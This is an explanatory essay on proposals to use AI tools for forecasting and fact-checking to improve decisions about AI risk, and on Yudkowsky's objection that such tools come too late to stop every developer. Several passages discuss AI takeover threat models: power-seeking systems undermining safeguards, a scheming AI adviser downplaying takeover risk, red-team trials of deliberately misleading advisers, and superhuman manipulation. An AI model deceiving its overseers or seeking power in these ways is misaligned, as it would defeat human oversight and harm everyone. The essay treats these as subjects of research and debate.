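# Using AI to improve public epistemics as a route to AI safety, and the objection that it is too slow

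## What the proposal is and what the objection says

AI for epistemics means building AI systems, or steering existing ones, to help people find out what is true. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* defines epistemics as how we "make sense of the world and figure out what's true". Forethought is a research organisation that studies how humanity might get through the arrival of very capable AI. Since 2024, its researchers and a fairly small number of people elsewhere have promoted such tools as a route to AI safety. They reason that officials, company leaders and voters would make fewer catastrophic mistakes with advanced AI if they understood it better. Critics reply that the improvement would come too late and would do nothing about the chips and rival states that could produce a dangerous AI.

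### What the tools would do

Public epistemics is how well a society, including its officials and company leaders, forms true beliefs about the matters it must decide. Suppose a minister has to decide whether a company may begin a large training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The company's scientists tell her their safeguards are sound. A university group warns that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and a third adviser thinks both sides are guessing. She cannot run the experiments herself, several of the people briefing her stand to gain or lose by her answer, and the company wants a reply within the month. Whether she reaches a roughly correct view depends on her intelligence, but also on who gets to see her and whether anyone has kept a record of which experts were right last time. Her colleagues' and voters' existing beliefs also matter, because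 they limit what she can do with a correct view.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes several tools that could inform her decision. An automated briefing would set out the relevant facts before she meets the company. She could enter a question into a forecasting service, as she would with a search engine, and get a probability as good as one from a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record at prediction. She could also ask for scenarios showing what would probably follow if she refused the run or allowed it on conditions. These are all forms of decision support, meaning AI forecasts, analysis or advice for people who must make a choice. Forethought offers them as early sketches and expects that the eventual tools may look quite different.

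Other proposals are for anyone who reads the news. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tracker of public figures' reliability. The software would collect a person's past statements, check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against later events and promises against conduct, and combine the results into a rating that readers could inspect. Forethought guesses that one such assessment would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. Another proposal would extend the "community notes" on X to the rest of the internet. On X, users write short corrections to misleading posts, and a correction appears if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. In the extended version, AI systems would write the notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would approve, so that a note could appear before a false claim had spread.

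Helping the whole public and helping the few people who decide are different tasks, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the other. The chief executive of Elicit, a company whose software helps people interpret scientific literature, drew a related distinction in an October 2025 talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* Some projects "raise the floor" by making everyone in society reason better, and others "raise the ceiling" by going beyond the best thinking that any human does now. Helping the minister fits neither description very well. A fact-checking layer for the whole internet is an indirect way to reach one person, and her decision matters whether or not she is among the clearest thinkers in the country. Lukas Finnveden, whose 2024 essays set out much of the programme, gives special weight to people in her position. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*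 (2024), he writes that he most wants decisions to be well informed when governments and the leading AI companies make them.

AI will change public epistemics whether or not anyone plans it. People already ask chatbots what they once asked search engines, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, treats language models as agents that shape what the public knows. The change could easily be for the worse. Forethought lists risks including a flood of plausible but wrong text, fabricated video and documents, automated propaganda, and people losing the habit of thinking critically because a machine does it for them. Supporters therefore claim only that deliberate work can push AI toward improving public reasoning, and that the work is worth doing early.

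### The catastrophe and the deadline

The programme is a response to the fear of a mistake that nobody can undo. Fenwick and Qureshi describe a common version of this fear in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, written for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. As companies build more powerful systems, some of those systems may develop long-term goals that nobody wanted. To achieve those goals, they may seek power and undermine the safeguards meant to contain them. In the worst case, they would disempower humanity or cause its extinction. The goals need not be hostile, since power is useful for almost any goal. Finnveden adds a more familiar worry, that someone will use new technology to make biological weapons.

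Engineers normally learn from failure, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this would not be possible with sufficiently powerful AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Developers can learn a great deal from weak systems, he argues, but the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful one would kill everybody and leave no one to try again. Yudkowsky thinks this outcome is close to certain on the present course, but even a modest chance of an irreversible error would be reason enough to want good judgement beforehand.

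Prevention therefore has to take effect within the critical period, which is the time left before some developer can build an AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Nobody knows how long that is. The Elicit talk described a scenario common among people who expect rapid progress, in which AI reaches roughly human level, developers set it to work on AI research, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) follows perhaps six to twelve months later. In that scenario, most of the useful work on reasoning tools has to come before the acceleration starts.

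Some of the available time goes on diffusion, the spread of a tool from its first version into ordinary use by people and institutions. For example, by late 2025 a bot had written community notes that X's readers approved, but most of the web had nothing similar. Diffusion may become the larger part of the problem. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the quality of the underlying models was the main obstacle two years earlier, but many useful tools could now probably run on existing models if somebody put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over more of that work, Forethought expects the hard part to be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure those tools are accurate where nobody can easily check.

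Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips, often called GPUs. A pivotal act is Yudkowsky's term for a single action large enough to stop anyone from causing an AI catastrophe for a long time. His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He says he does not advocate this, and that it only slightly overestimates how much power a real pivotal act would take. A weak pivotal act would achieve the same result with an AI too weak to be dangerous, but Yudkowsky says no such act exists.

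### How the dispute arose

The best-known statement of the objection is a brief remark in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, which Yudkowsky published in June 2022. In the seventh item, where he denied that there are weak pivotal acts, he described improving public epistemics by using GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI language model, to post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He wrote that this "will be cool" but would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If somebody stopped Facebook, he added, an open-source group would destroy the world within a year. He used the idea as an example of a proposal mild enough for ordinary politics but too weak to matter.

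In January 2024 Finnveden published Forethought's *Project ideas*, which proposed, among other things, training AI systems to forecast, founding organisations that would use AI to investigate important questions, and campaigning for laws against manipulative persuasion by AI. The first subject he wanted good AI advice on was the risk that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would seize power. He conceded that it was unclear whether AI would, by default, be able to give such advice before or after it gained the abilities that create that risk. His second essay, in August 2024, distinguished making AI better at finding things out from getting its findings spread and appropriately trusted.

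In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made a broader proposal in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. It covered epistemic tools and two other groups: tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation and treaty monitoring, and tools against particular dangers, such as software that does AI safety research or screens for new pathogens. They thought that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk (threats of human extinction or comparable ruin) should already be focusing on this whole area.

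Institutions followed on a modest scale. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid researchers and builders between $25,000 and $50,000 each for twelve weeks of work, from July to October 2025. The foundation said the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk". 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career profile that Qureshi wrote in September 2025, was much more guarded. Qureshi recommended the field only "sometimes", warned that some of the work could do harm, and guessed that a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people would be about right for now, but noted that Forethought's researchers were more optimistic than that.

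Supporters now propose more than what Yudkowsky mocked. His example was a bot that argues with the public, but they also propose forecasts for ministers and the boards of AI companies. His reasons, if they are sound, would count against those forecasts too, though less obviously, because a minister, unlike a Twitter user, can stop a training run.

### Two claims, three positions, five questions

The objection makes two claims, one about time and one about power. The first is that the effects would come after the critical period, because developers need time to build the tools, people take longer to adopt them, and changed beliefs take longer still to become law or company policy. Supporters share much of this worry. 80,000 Hours concedes that if society waits for good decision-making tools, they may not arrive until AGI is already here, which might be too late to avoid a catastrophe. Elicit's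 chief executive raised the doubt in the title of his talk and said at the end that he did not know the answer.

The claim about power is that better beliefs, even if they came in time, would not change how much compute exists or remove the reasons firms and governments have to use it. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A supporter therefore has to show how better beliefs would lead to restraint in more than one country, because even if the minister refuses the run, somebody must also deal with the company's competitor abroad.

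The two claims are independent, and either would rule out the programme as a means of prevention if it were true of every tool and every user. Supporters think neither is true that generally. They expect many of the worst outcomes to come from errors that the people responsible would not want to make, so better information could prevent them if it reached the right people. Critics think only a pivotal act, or a worldwide halt to progress in chips and software, would remove the danger. Others, taking a middle position, accept that no reasoning tool will stop every dangerous developer but think no single measure has to. They think better public reasoning could be one of many partial measures that together lower the risk, or that it could give other measures more time to work.

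The parties differ on five questions, most of them open to evidence:

- Do the tools move belief towards the truth? A system that argues well may argue well for anything. What supporters need is asymmetric persuasion, the degree to which an AI persuades people of true claims more easily than of false ones.
- Do ministers, officials and executives use AI forecasts and advice, and do they decide better when they do?
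- Can anyone detect lies, whether a person or an AI system tells them, reliably enough to make promises about AI checkable? This bears on verification, which means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it. Rivals who cannot check on each other have little reason to hold back.
- Would the tools arrive, and get through diffusion, within the critical period?
- Would better understanding restrain the owners of chips and the governments of rival states? Algorithmic progress makes this harder over time. It is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same AI capability with less compute, so the number of actors whom somebody would have to restrain keeps growing.

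## Why supporters expect better-informed decisions to lower the risk

The main argument for the programme starts from the premise that hardly any head of government or chief executive wants AI systems to seize control from humanity, since they would lose their own power too. If it happens anyway, the most likely explanation is that somebody who could have prevented it underestimated the danger. Finnveden, in his August 2024 essay for Forethought, calls such mistakes "unforced errors", a tennis term for points lost through a player's own mistake rather than the opponent's skill. He thinks they account for most of the risk of an AI takeover. He thinks the same of human extinction generally, because he strongly suspects that the many powerful people who do not want it could stop the few who do.

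Better information can only prevent mistakes. It won't stop someone who wants a catastrophe, and may even help them, so the argument depends on mistakes causing more of the risk than malice does. 80,000 Hours guesses that they do, since people with truly malicious aims seem uncommon. In its view, most harmful decisions happen because people misread a situation, fail to foresee the consequences, or cannot find an arrangement that would be better for everyone.

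### The size of the gain

Finnveden puts a rough figure on the effect. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover, he writes, his own probability of one would more than halve. (A person is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 per cent likely happen about seven times in ten.) Suppose, then, that the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, that it would fall to 5 per cent if the people who decide became well calibrated, and that work on AI for epistemics has a 5 per cent chance of bringing this about. The gain is

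0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25 percentage points, which takes the risk from 10 per cent to 9.75. If a takeover killed everyone, that would be worth about 20 million lives in expectation, out of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Someone who accepts the inputs can therefore think the work very valuable and still expect it to fail.

All three inputs are guesses. The 10 per cent and the 5 per cent are round numbers chosen for the example, and the halving is Finnveden's personal judgement, for which he gives no calculation. The result is proportional to each input, so if the work had a 0.5 per cent chance of success instead of 5 per cent, the gain would fall to 0.025 points. The chance of success is also the hardest input to estimate, because success requires the tools to be accurate and the right people to believe them, both within the critical period.

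The halving may also be too generous. Finnveden describes how his estimate would change if he learned that people were going to judge the risk well. But a world where people judge the risk well is probably better off in other ways too. Its institutions may be more competent, or AI may have developed slowly enough for the warning signs to be clear. Some of the fall in his estimate would come from those advantages, and giving leaders a forecasting tool would not provide them in a world that lacked them.

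### Cheap advice that rivals can check

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Finnveden credits with many of these ideas, has described in most detail how leaders might come to hold better beliefs. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI could most strikingly change how people answer questions they now leave to subjective judgement, such as what a foreign government intends or what a new law will lead to. The evidence may support a 70 per cent probability that a claim is true, but people who find the claim convenient act as if it were certain, and their opponents act as if it were false. An AI system trained only to predict accurately could give both sides the 70 per cent estimate.

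Shulman uses COVID-19 as an example. Local officials in Wuhan may have had career reasons to play down the first cases. With an AI adviser that their superiors also trusted, they could have reported the outbreak and cited the advice if anyone complained. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its test and meanwhile kept others from testing. An AI adviser could have shown the president how the delay would affect his chances of re-election. European governments later haggled over vaccine prices and, by Shulman's estimate, lost 10 or 100 dollars for every dollar they saved.

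In most of these cases some experts already knew the better course, and the AI's advice would have helped by making that course less risky for officials to take. A politician who pays early for an unproven vaccine can cite the AI's forecast if the vaccine fails, but has no such excuse for ignoring a forecast that every voter can look up. Shulman thinks the political effect could be enormous even if only 5 per cent of voters took these assessments seriously and switched parties because of them.

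None of this works unless people have good reason to trust the AI adviser. Shulman imagines someone asking ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and getting an answer that suits OpenAI. He proposes that computer scientists on the left and on the right check each other. Each side would train a model for predictive accuracy, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's inner workings, to find what it represents as true. If the results matched, a bystander who didn't understand the details would still have a reason to believe them, much as people can believe that dinosaurs existed because scientists of every religion agree that they did. Shulman calls this ability to verify honesty a potentially critical "linchpin".

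The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable at any level of intelligence, that people often distrust good advice, and that politics is a contest for power. An opposition party, for example, might ask its AI how to slow down a vaccine so that it can win an election. Shulman answered that some people forecast better than others, so such questions are at least partly answerable. He said leaders can rely on systems that their own allies have built or audited, without first persuading everyone else. He added that sabotage helps a party only when voters blame the wrong side, which good information would make less common. He conceded that AI could also produce polished propaganda for views that hardly any experts now support. His best guess is that the effect on public knowledge will be strongly positive, but he expects it to be large whether it is good or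 bad.

A takeover by AI is a harder case than a pandemic. Outbreaks recur, so an adviser could build a record on small ones before a large one came, but nobody can score forecasts of a takeover in advance. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden accepts that forecasts more than a year ahead will have no known outcomes to learn from. He would use forecasts of one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument do well, then apply those to the longer questions. The adviser would also be the kind of system under suspicion, and an AI that intended to seize power would have reason to call the risk small. Finnveden therefore proposes trials in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can, to see whether the people taking the advice notice. If they do not, he would assume that a scheming AI could mislead them too.

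### What Finnveden wants to change

Finnveden does not expect capable AI to improve public reasoning by itself, so the Forethought essay sets out three goals. One is good norms for AI that does original research. He wants governments and companies to suppress as few of its findings as possible, and developers to disclose how their systems reached them. He suggests a government agency, non-partisan in practice as well as in name, that would use AI to inform decisions or check how other departments use it. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s to make Congress less reliant on the president's budget staff. Few people can inspect an AI system themselves, so he also wants as many people as possible to have a technically competent organization they trust to do it for them. That probably requires several organizations with different politics.

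He also wants norms for AI systems that talk to people and answer their questions. Independent evaluators would publish how often each system says false things and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. They could also have people discuss a subject with the AI, then test whether those people answer related questions better or worse than before. Finnveden would consider a law against paying a developer to make its AI favour the payer. Walmart could still run a chatbot that praised Walmart, but it could not pay OpenAI to have ChatGPT do so. He is wary of general laws against AI falsehoods, because a government could use them against its opponents.

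The remaining goal is for AI's ability to find and convey the truth to develop faster than its more dangerous abilities. One measure of this is asymmetric persuasion. Another is how useful AI is for understanding the world, through forecasting, policy analysis or philosophy, compared with how useful it is for building things such as new software, robots or biological techniques. Finnveden suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be safer for understanding to advance first. He thinks the two can be separated to some extent because builders get quick, clear feedback, can often reduce a problem to mathematics, and can try one idea after another until something works. A person judging whether a treaty will hold has little data and only one attempt, so training methods designed for poor feedback should help her more than they help an engineer.

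His last measure compares the knowledge in AI systems with what their developers can extract. An AI trained to predict share prices might develop a detailed model of the economy, but its developers would see only its price predictions. Knowledge that could inform decisions would go unused. The gap is also dangerous because a system with hostile aims could use abilities that nobody knew it had.

### Why early choices might last

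The case for working on good AI advice now is less obvious if it will arrive eventually anyway. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman thinks any advanced society will be technically able to forecast well, just as it will know that germs cause disease. But he worries that people may suppress the results, or that the ability may come too late for the first big decisions about AI. Finnveden adds several reasons why early choices could persist, though he considers them less solid than his argument that the subject is important.

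Bad reasoning can perpetuate itself, because people who reason badly also judge methods badly and may fail to recognise a better one. Finnveden gives an extreme example in *Project ideas*, his earlier essay for Forethought. Some people may ask their AI assistants to shield them from arguments for views they find repugnant, and if one of those views is correct, they may never find out. Reputation also takes years to build, so an organisation that people are to trust during a crisis needs to start well beforehand. One that starts early may keep its lead over later rivals.

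He also appeals to a veil of ignorance, where people do not yet know whom a rule will favour. Someone who believes her opinions are true will expect a reliable method to confirm them, so she may endorse it before seeing its results. If the results then contradict her opinions, she has a motive to call the method unreliable. This argument seems weaker for AI risk than for other disputes, because anyone can already ask a chatbot whether AI is dangerous and may judge such methods by the answer. Finnveden acknowledges that people may reject a new method because it resembles an old one they dislike.

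Some technical work is also hard to postpone, according to the same Forethought essay of August 2024. One way to test long-range forecasting is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it what happened next. Developers could obtain many such models by feeding in their training data in chronological order, but they would have to decide on this before an expensive run began, and would want smaller trials first to show that it did no harm. People already know what happened in the past few years, so experiments on how AI advice affects human forecasts must use questions about the future, and researchers have to wait for the answers.

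### What to build first

In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, Benjamin Todd argues that someone who thinks transformative AI may come soon could build something useful that improves as AI does, so that faster AI progress also makes them better able to help. An organisation that uses AI to forecast and to inform decisions fits this description. Todd expects the people in charge to face questions such as how likely a given AI system is to have goals its makers did not intend, possibly while a century of technological progress happens in under five years. He argues that answering these questions slightly better could be worth a great deal in almost any future.

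In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects much of the work that improves AI forecasting today to be irrelevant within a couple of years, either because larger models will do the same thing unaided or because AI companies will do it with more money. He would prefer projects that can use growing amounts of compute. For example, one AI system could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another could forecast the answers, and a third could read the paper and mark the forecasts, producing almost unlimited training data. Even short-lived tools may be useful as demonstrations. If an AI company's leaders see early that AI can give them good strategic advice, they may assign people and compute to this use before they need it.

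In their March 2025 paper for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe three clusters of tools, each serving a step people must take when they face a new danger. Epistemic tools help people see the danger coming, coordination tools help them agree on a response, and tools against particular dangers help them carry it out. The first cluster also includes help with moral philosophy, where they fear subtle but catastrophic errors, and the third includes better information security, which makes a powerful model harder to steal. They warn that small groups could use coordination tools to seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could also make extortion easier.

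The authors think around 30 per cent of people in the existential-risk field should focus on this work, but that figure covers all three clusters, not just forecasting and fact-checking tools. They give no calculation for it. They argue that the area is neglected, that one person can direct a great deal of machine labour, and that many people can work side by side without competing for the same few positions of influence, as people in politics do. They also suggest that this work may be more promising than policy work if AI outpaces governments' ability to respond. This last reason supports automated safety research better than it supports advice to ministers, because a well-advised minister still has to act through a government.

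### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

The reason leaders misjudge a risk determines which epistemic tools would prevent the most errors. If the best-informed people already know the answer but leaders have not taken it in, the tools need to spread that knowledge, which is close to what Elicit's chief executive calls raising the floor. If nobody knows the answer, the tools have to raise the ceiling by helping people find it. Shulman describes COVID-19 as mostly a failure to take in what was already known. The danger from AI looks more like a question nobody can answer yet, since people who have studied it for years give very different probabilities.

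As one way to raise the floor, the Elicit talk proposed publishing tests of chatbots' intellectual habits. One would measure whether ChatGPT favors OpenAI over its competitors. Another would measure how easily a user can push a model into changing its answer, and a third whether its answers are so vague that no outcome could prove them wrong. The speaker was surprised that so few of these tests existed and expected AI companies to change their models once the results became widely known.

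He favoured scenario modelling to raise the ceiling. An analyst asked about Kenya's future might list social, technological and economic factors, divide each into smaller parts, and judge how likely and how important every part is. A person soon gets tired or runs out of time, but a machine can assess thousands of items equally thoroughly. He hoped that a system would eventually search a huge tree of possible events and responses, as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, searched possible moves. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it millions of times. Forecasts about AI policy have none of these advantages, and Finnveden's methods for poor feedback are meant to address this difficulty.

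### Who pays for the work and who does it

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that only a handful of projects were building tools of this kind, while companies were investing billions of dollars in more general AI agents. Elicit is one of these projects, and Decision Mate is another. Decision Mate is developing an AI mediator that talks to every member of a group in parallel and looks for a decision they can all accept. Finnveden noted that by August 2024 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had paid the company FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting, and that the forecasting platform Metaculus was running a series of contests only for bots.

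The Future of Life Foundation set up its 2025 fellowship to get more such projects started. Fellows spent twelve weeks scoping an idea and working on a pilot, with guidance from specialists in related fields, so the fellowship mainly produced prototypes and early-stage projects. It ended in October 2025. In his talk that month, Elicit's chief executive credited the foundation with supporting many projects in the area through the fellowship. The foundation also funded Cotton-Barratt's work on the paper about the three clusters.

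Funders and advocates overlap a good deal. Finnveden credits Shulman with many of his ideas, and Todd credits Shulman with the startup idea. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt commented on the Elicit talk, and the 80,000 Hours profile draws extensively on the Forethought paper. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent endorsements.

Philanthropic money may be necessary because customers want other things. Most Elicit users ask about medicine and pharmaceuticals. 80,000 Hours expects traders to pay for forecasts of financial markets, but sees much less demand for forecasts on other subjects or for help with ethics. It also warns that the work could backfire, because a system that forecasts well may also plan well, which would make it more dangerous if its goals were bad, and because a group with better tools than its rivals could use them to take power. 80,000 Hours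 still expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, partly because it believes few people intend harm, which is also the premise of the argument from unforced errors.

### Leaders who understand the risk and race anyway

A leader could judge the danger correctly and still go ahead because a rival would otherwise get there first. Better information about the danger might not change that decision. In a note to his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden calls such races another significant reason to worry about AI takeover. He expects them when the participants think the gap between winning and losing to a rival is about as large as the gap between losing and a takeover.

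An invented example shows why that comparison matters. Suppose two states each score winning the race at 100, losing it at 50 and an AI takeover at 0. If both race, there is a 20 per cent chance of takeover, and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so racing is worth 0.8 × 75 = 60 to each. If one state withdraws, the other can take more care and the chance of takeover drops to 10 per cent, but the state that withdrew gets only 0.9 × 50 = 45. A leader who knows these numbers will race. If she scored losing at 90, racing would be worth 76 and withdrawing 81, and she would stop even if her rival did not. Her decision can therefore depend as much on her beliefs about life after a rival's victory as on her beliefs about AI.

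Correct beliefs about takeover still have some value in the first version of the example. Suppose both states could agree to stop until the danger had passed, and would then have an equal chance of winning, which is worth 75 to each. A leader who wrongly put the chance of takeover at 2 per cent would value racing at 73.5 and see little point in negotiating. A leader who knew it was 20 per cent would value racing at 60, 15 less than an agreement, so she would have a strong reason to seek one if she could trust the other side to keep it.

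Finnveden reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. He expects that a government that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop the race among its own companies. He is less sure how a race between countries would end, but is fairly optimistic that it would if everyone involved put the chance at, say, 20 per cent or more. On this account, the argument from unforced errors is strongest within one country, because ending a race between countries also requires an agreement, which information alone cannot produce.

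The earlier calculation put the risk at 10 per cent, which is below the threshold at which he expects a race between countries to stop. On his view, then, telling leaders that figure would not be enough. Forecasts would have to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, so that leaders' estimates for the dangerous ones rose above the threshold. If one advanced system in ten were dangerous, a forecaster who gave every system a 10 per cent chance of causing a takeover would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not show leaders which system to stop.

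## Why critics say informed debate would not stop the next developer

Yudkowsky thinks that even a forecaster who could pick out the one dangerous AI system in ten would only postpone the catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* gives an example in which researchers learn to read the inner workings of an AI that is still too weak to kill everyone, and find that it is planning to do so. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, might then refuse to run it, and Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world two years later. DeepMind would have been right about the danger and acted on it, but everyone would still die, because knowing that one system is hostile doesn't show anybody how to build a stronger one that isn't.

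### The argument as a list of premises

Yudkowsky makes his case against better public reasoning in passing, across several items of a list that is mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Some developer will become able to build an AI that could kill everyone, and on the present course nobody will know how to make such an AI safe.
2. About two years later, five other developers will be able to build one too, and their number will keep growing.
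3. One developer who goes ahead is enough to destroy the world.
4. Better public argument takes away nobody's ability to build such an AI. At most it makes people less willing to.
5. It will not make every capable developer unwilling before one of them goes ahead.

If all five are true, better public argument will not prevent the catastrophe. This is why he says that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter "will not actually prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world".

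Yudkowsky argues for some of these premises much more than for others. Most of *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody will know how to make a powerful AI safe, a claim many researchers reject.

He also expects more developers to become capable, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He expects this to let weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's compute, do what only the leader could do before. This reasoning supports a growing number of capable developers, but not the figures of "two years" or "five", for which he offers no calculation. Elsewhere in the same text, he allows the next developer six months, one year or three years. The difference matters because a government could do much more in three years than in six months.

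The claim that one developer is enough follows almost directly from the claim that nobody can control such a system, because it would then make little difference who switches it on. This holds only if other people, with AI systems of their own, could not contain the damage.

The claim that argument does not take away anyone's ability to build AI is plainly true of a bot on Twitter, but less clearly true of advice to a minister, who can stop a company's training run. Yudkowsky's answer is that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. One minister cannot bring that about, though a sufficiently broad agreement between governments might.

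He offers the least support for the last premise, which bears most directly on public epistemics. His evidence is that leaders of some large developers openly disdain talk of AGI safety, and he names Facebook's laboratory. That was one laboratory's attitude in 2022, and he doesn't show that evidence could not have changed it. But a supporter has to account for every developer, because the critic needs only one who stays unpersuaded.

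### How restraint multiplies across developers

A simple calculation, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how much supporters might have to prove. If *n* developers decide independently and each refrains with probability *p*, the chance that all of them refrain is *p*ⁿ. The probabilities below are invented.

| Number of developers | Chance that each refrains | Chance that all refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
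| 5 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

With five developers, the supporters' case is fairly strong. If better information raised each developer's chance of refraining from 0.90 to 0.97, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall from 41 per cent to 14 per cent. With fifty developers, the same improvement would leave a 78 per cent chance that at least one went ahead, and each developer would have to be about 99.8 per cent reliable to reduce that to 10 per cent. Persuasion is therefore worth most early on, while there are few developers.

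Informing nearly every developer may not be enough either. Suppose the information reaches four of the five developers, who each refrain with probability 0.97, while the fifth stays at 0.90. The probability that all five refrain is then 0.80. If the fifth developer's probability of refraining is only 0.50, the joint probability drops to 0.44, and it could not exceed 0.50 even if the other four were certain to refrain.

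In the table, each developer also decides only once. If each of five developers has a 3 per cent chance of going ahead each year, the chance that all of them hold back for five years is 0.97 to the power of 25, or about 0.47. That chance would be lower if more developers became capable in the meantime, which is why Yudkowsky says that restraint only delays the deadline.

Independence is the least realistic assumption in this calculation. Developers read the same research, hire from the same laboratories and may answer to the same governments. A frightening accident or a new law would affect many of them at once. In the extreme case, either all developers see a convincing warning and stop, with probability 0.90, or none do. Each developer still refrains with probability 0.90, as in the first row of the table, but the probability that all five refrain is now also 0.90 instead of 0.59. For fifty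 developers who each refrain with probability 0.97, the probability that all of them refrain rises from 0.22 to 0.97. Improving public epistemics might have this effect, since a forecast that everyone trusts reaches all the developers together.

Dependence between developers' decisions can also lower the chance that they all refrain. When four developers hold back, the fifth has more to gain and may go ahead because the others did not. If at most one developer ever went ahead, five developers who each refrained with probability 0.90 would all refrain only half the time. The chance that all five refrain could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, and multiplying the individual probabilities is not enough to determine where in that range it lies.

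### Why a weak pivotal act would not be enough

Yudkowsky had set out the time limit in September 2021, the year before *AGI Ruin*, in a series of online conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than he was. Yudkowsky said that in the best case, after people had overcome many other social difficulties, only a very few developers would have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. They could agree among themselves not to scale it up to the point where it destroyed the world. Then too many others would have it, so somebody would first have to use the AI to do something that kept the world from ending "in 3 months or 2 years".

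It would be hard for a fact-checking service to stop additional developers, because the service would have to change what people believe, and then what they do, before those developers arrived.

A weak pivotal act would use an AI too weak to be dangerous to stop everyone else from building AGI. It would have to be something people cannot already do, or they would not need to wait for the AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that people have looked for such an act and found none because none exists, and that there is no reason one should. He argues that preventing every other AGI takes a great deal of power, and that the developers who would have to be stopped are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Anyone who cannot stop them now would need an AI that can work out how, and an AI that capable would no longer be weak enough to be safe.

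Yudkowsky's reason for ruling out weak acts has some force, but it applies only to things that people could not figure out how to do. Other things may be beyond people today because they cost too much, even though people know how to do them. Checking every factual claim that officials make, or giving every regulator a large staff of good forecasters, requires no superhuman insight, but it does require more skilled labour than anyone will pay for. An AI no cleverer than a competent analyst could supply that labour if it were cheap enough. Yudkowsky's reason doesn't settle whether the result would stop every developer.

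Ngo objected instead that the idea of a pivotal act seemed to build in "doom by default". If every proposal must save the world on its own, almost all of them fail, including measures that would do a lot of good in combination. Yudkowsky offered to discuss this. He said that many people were optimistic because they supposed that less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world, and that his disagreement with them mattered a great deal to his own view. Ngo agreed to keep using the pivotal-act framework for the time being, and they turned to how minds work.

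Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions in principle. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that, since an AI could perhaps become superhuman at proofs without becoming dangerous. But he couldn't think of a theorem that would help.

### The capability dilemma

Towards the end of their second session, Ngo proposed two acts close to what supporters of AI for epistemics have in mind. The first was to monitor all potential AGI projects so well that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either worrying that the other was secretly racing. The second was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would scare the world's most important decision-makers into holding back progress.

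Yudkowsky rejected both monitoring and compelling arguments. He said that countries have never behaved in a way that would allow such monitoring, and that any monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how had spread. He also asked why, if it was possible, anyone should wait for AI to do it. He equated compelling arguments with "superhuman manipulation", which he called just about the worst domain in which to try to make an AI safe.

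His answer implies that an AI strong enough to transform how a society judges things may itself be one of the systems people should fear, while a weaker one will change too little. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with weaker AI by joking that he could build Ngo "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

The case for the dangerous side of the dilemma starts from the overlap between abilities. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where training a system to drive red cars well also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. Persuading a sceptical head of government takes an understanding of what moves her, whether the claim is true or false. In *AGI Ruin*, he counts any AI that can communicate with people and is clever enough to treat them as "manipulable machinery" among the systems on which a first failure could be fatal.

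People might not be able to protect themselves by inspecting what such an AI told them. Yudkowsky imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. She could study every part and still not understand why cold air came out, because she wouldn't know the physics. He thinks human minds are just as poorly understood, so a superintelligence could influence people in ways they would not recognise even while looking at them. He also argues that if people can trace all the effects of an AI's plan before they carry it out, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain, and they gain little by asking it.

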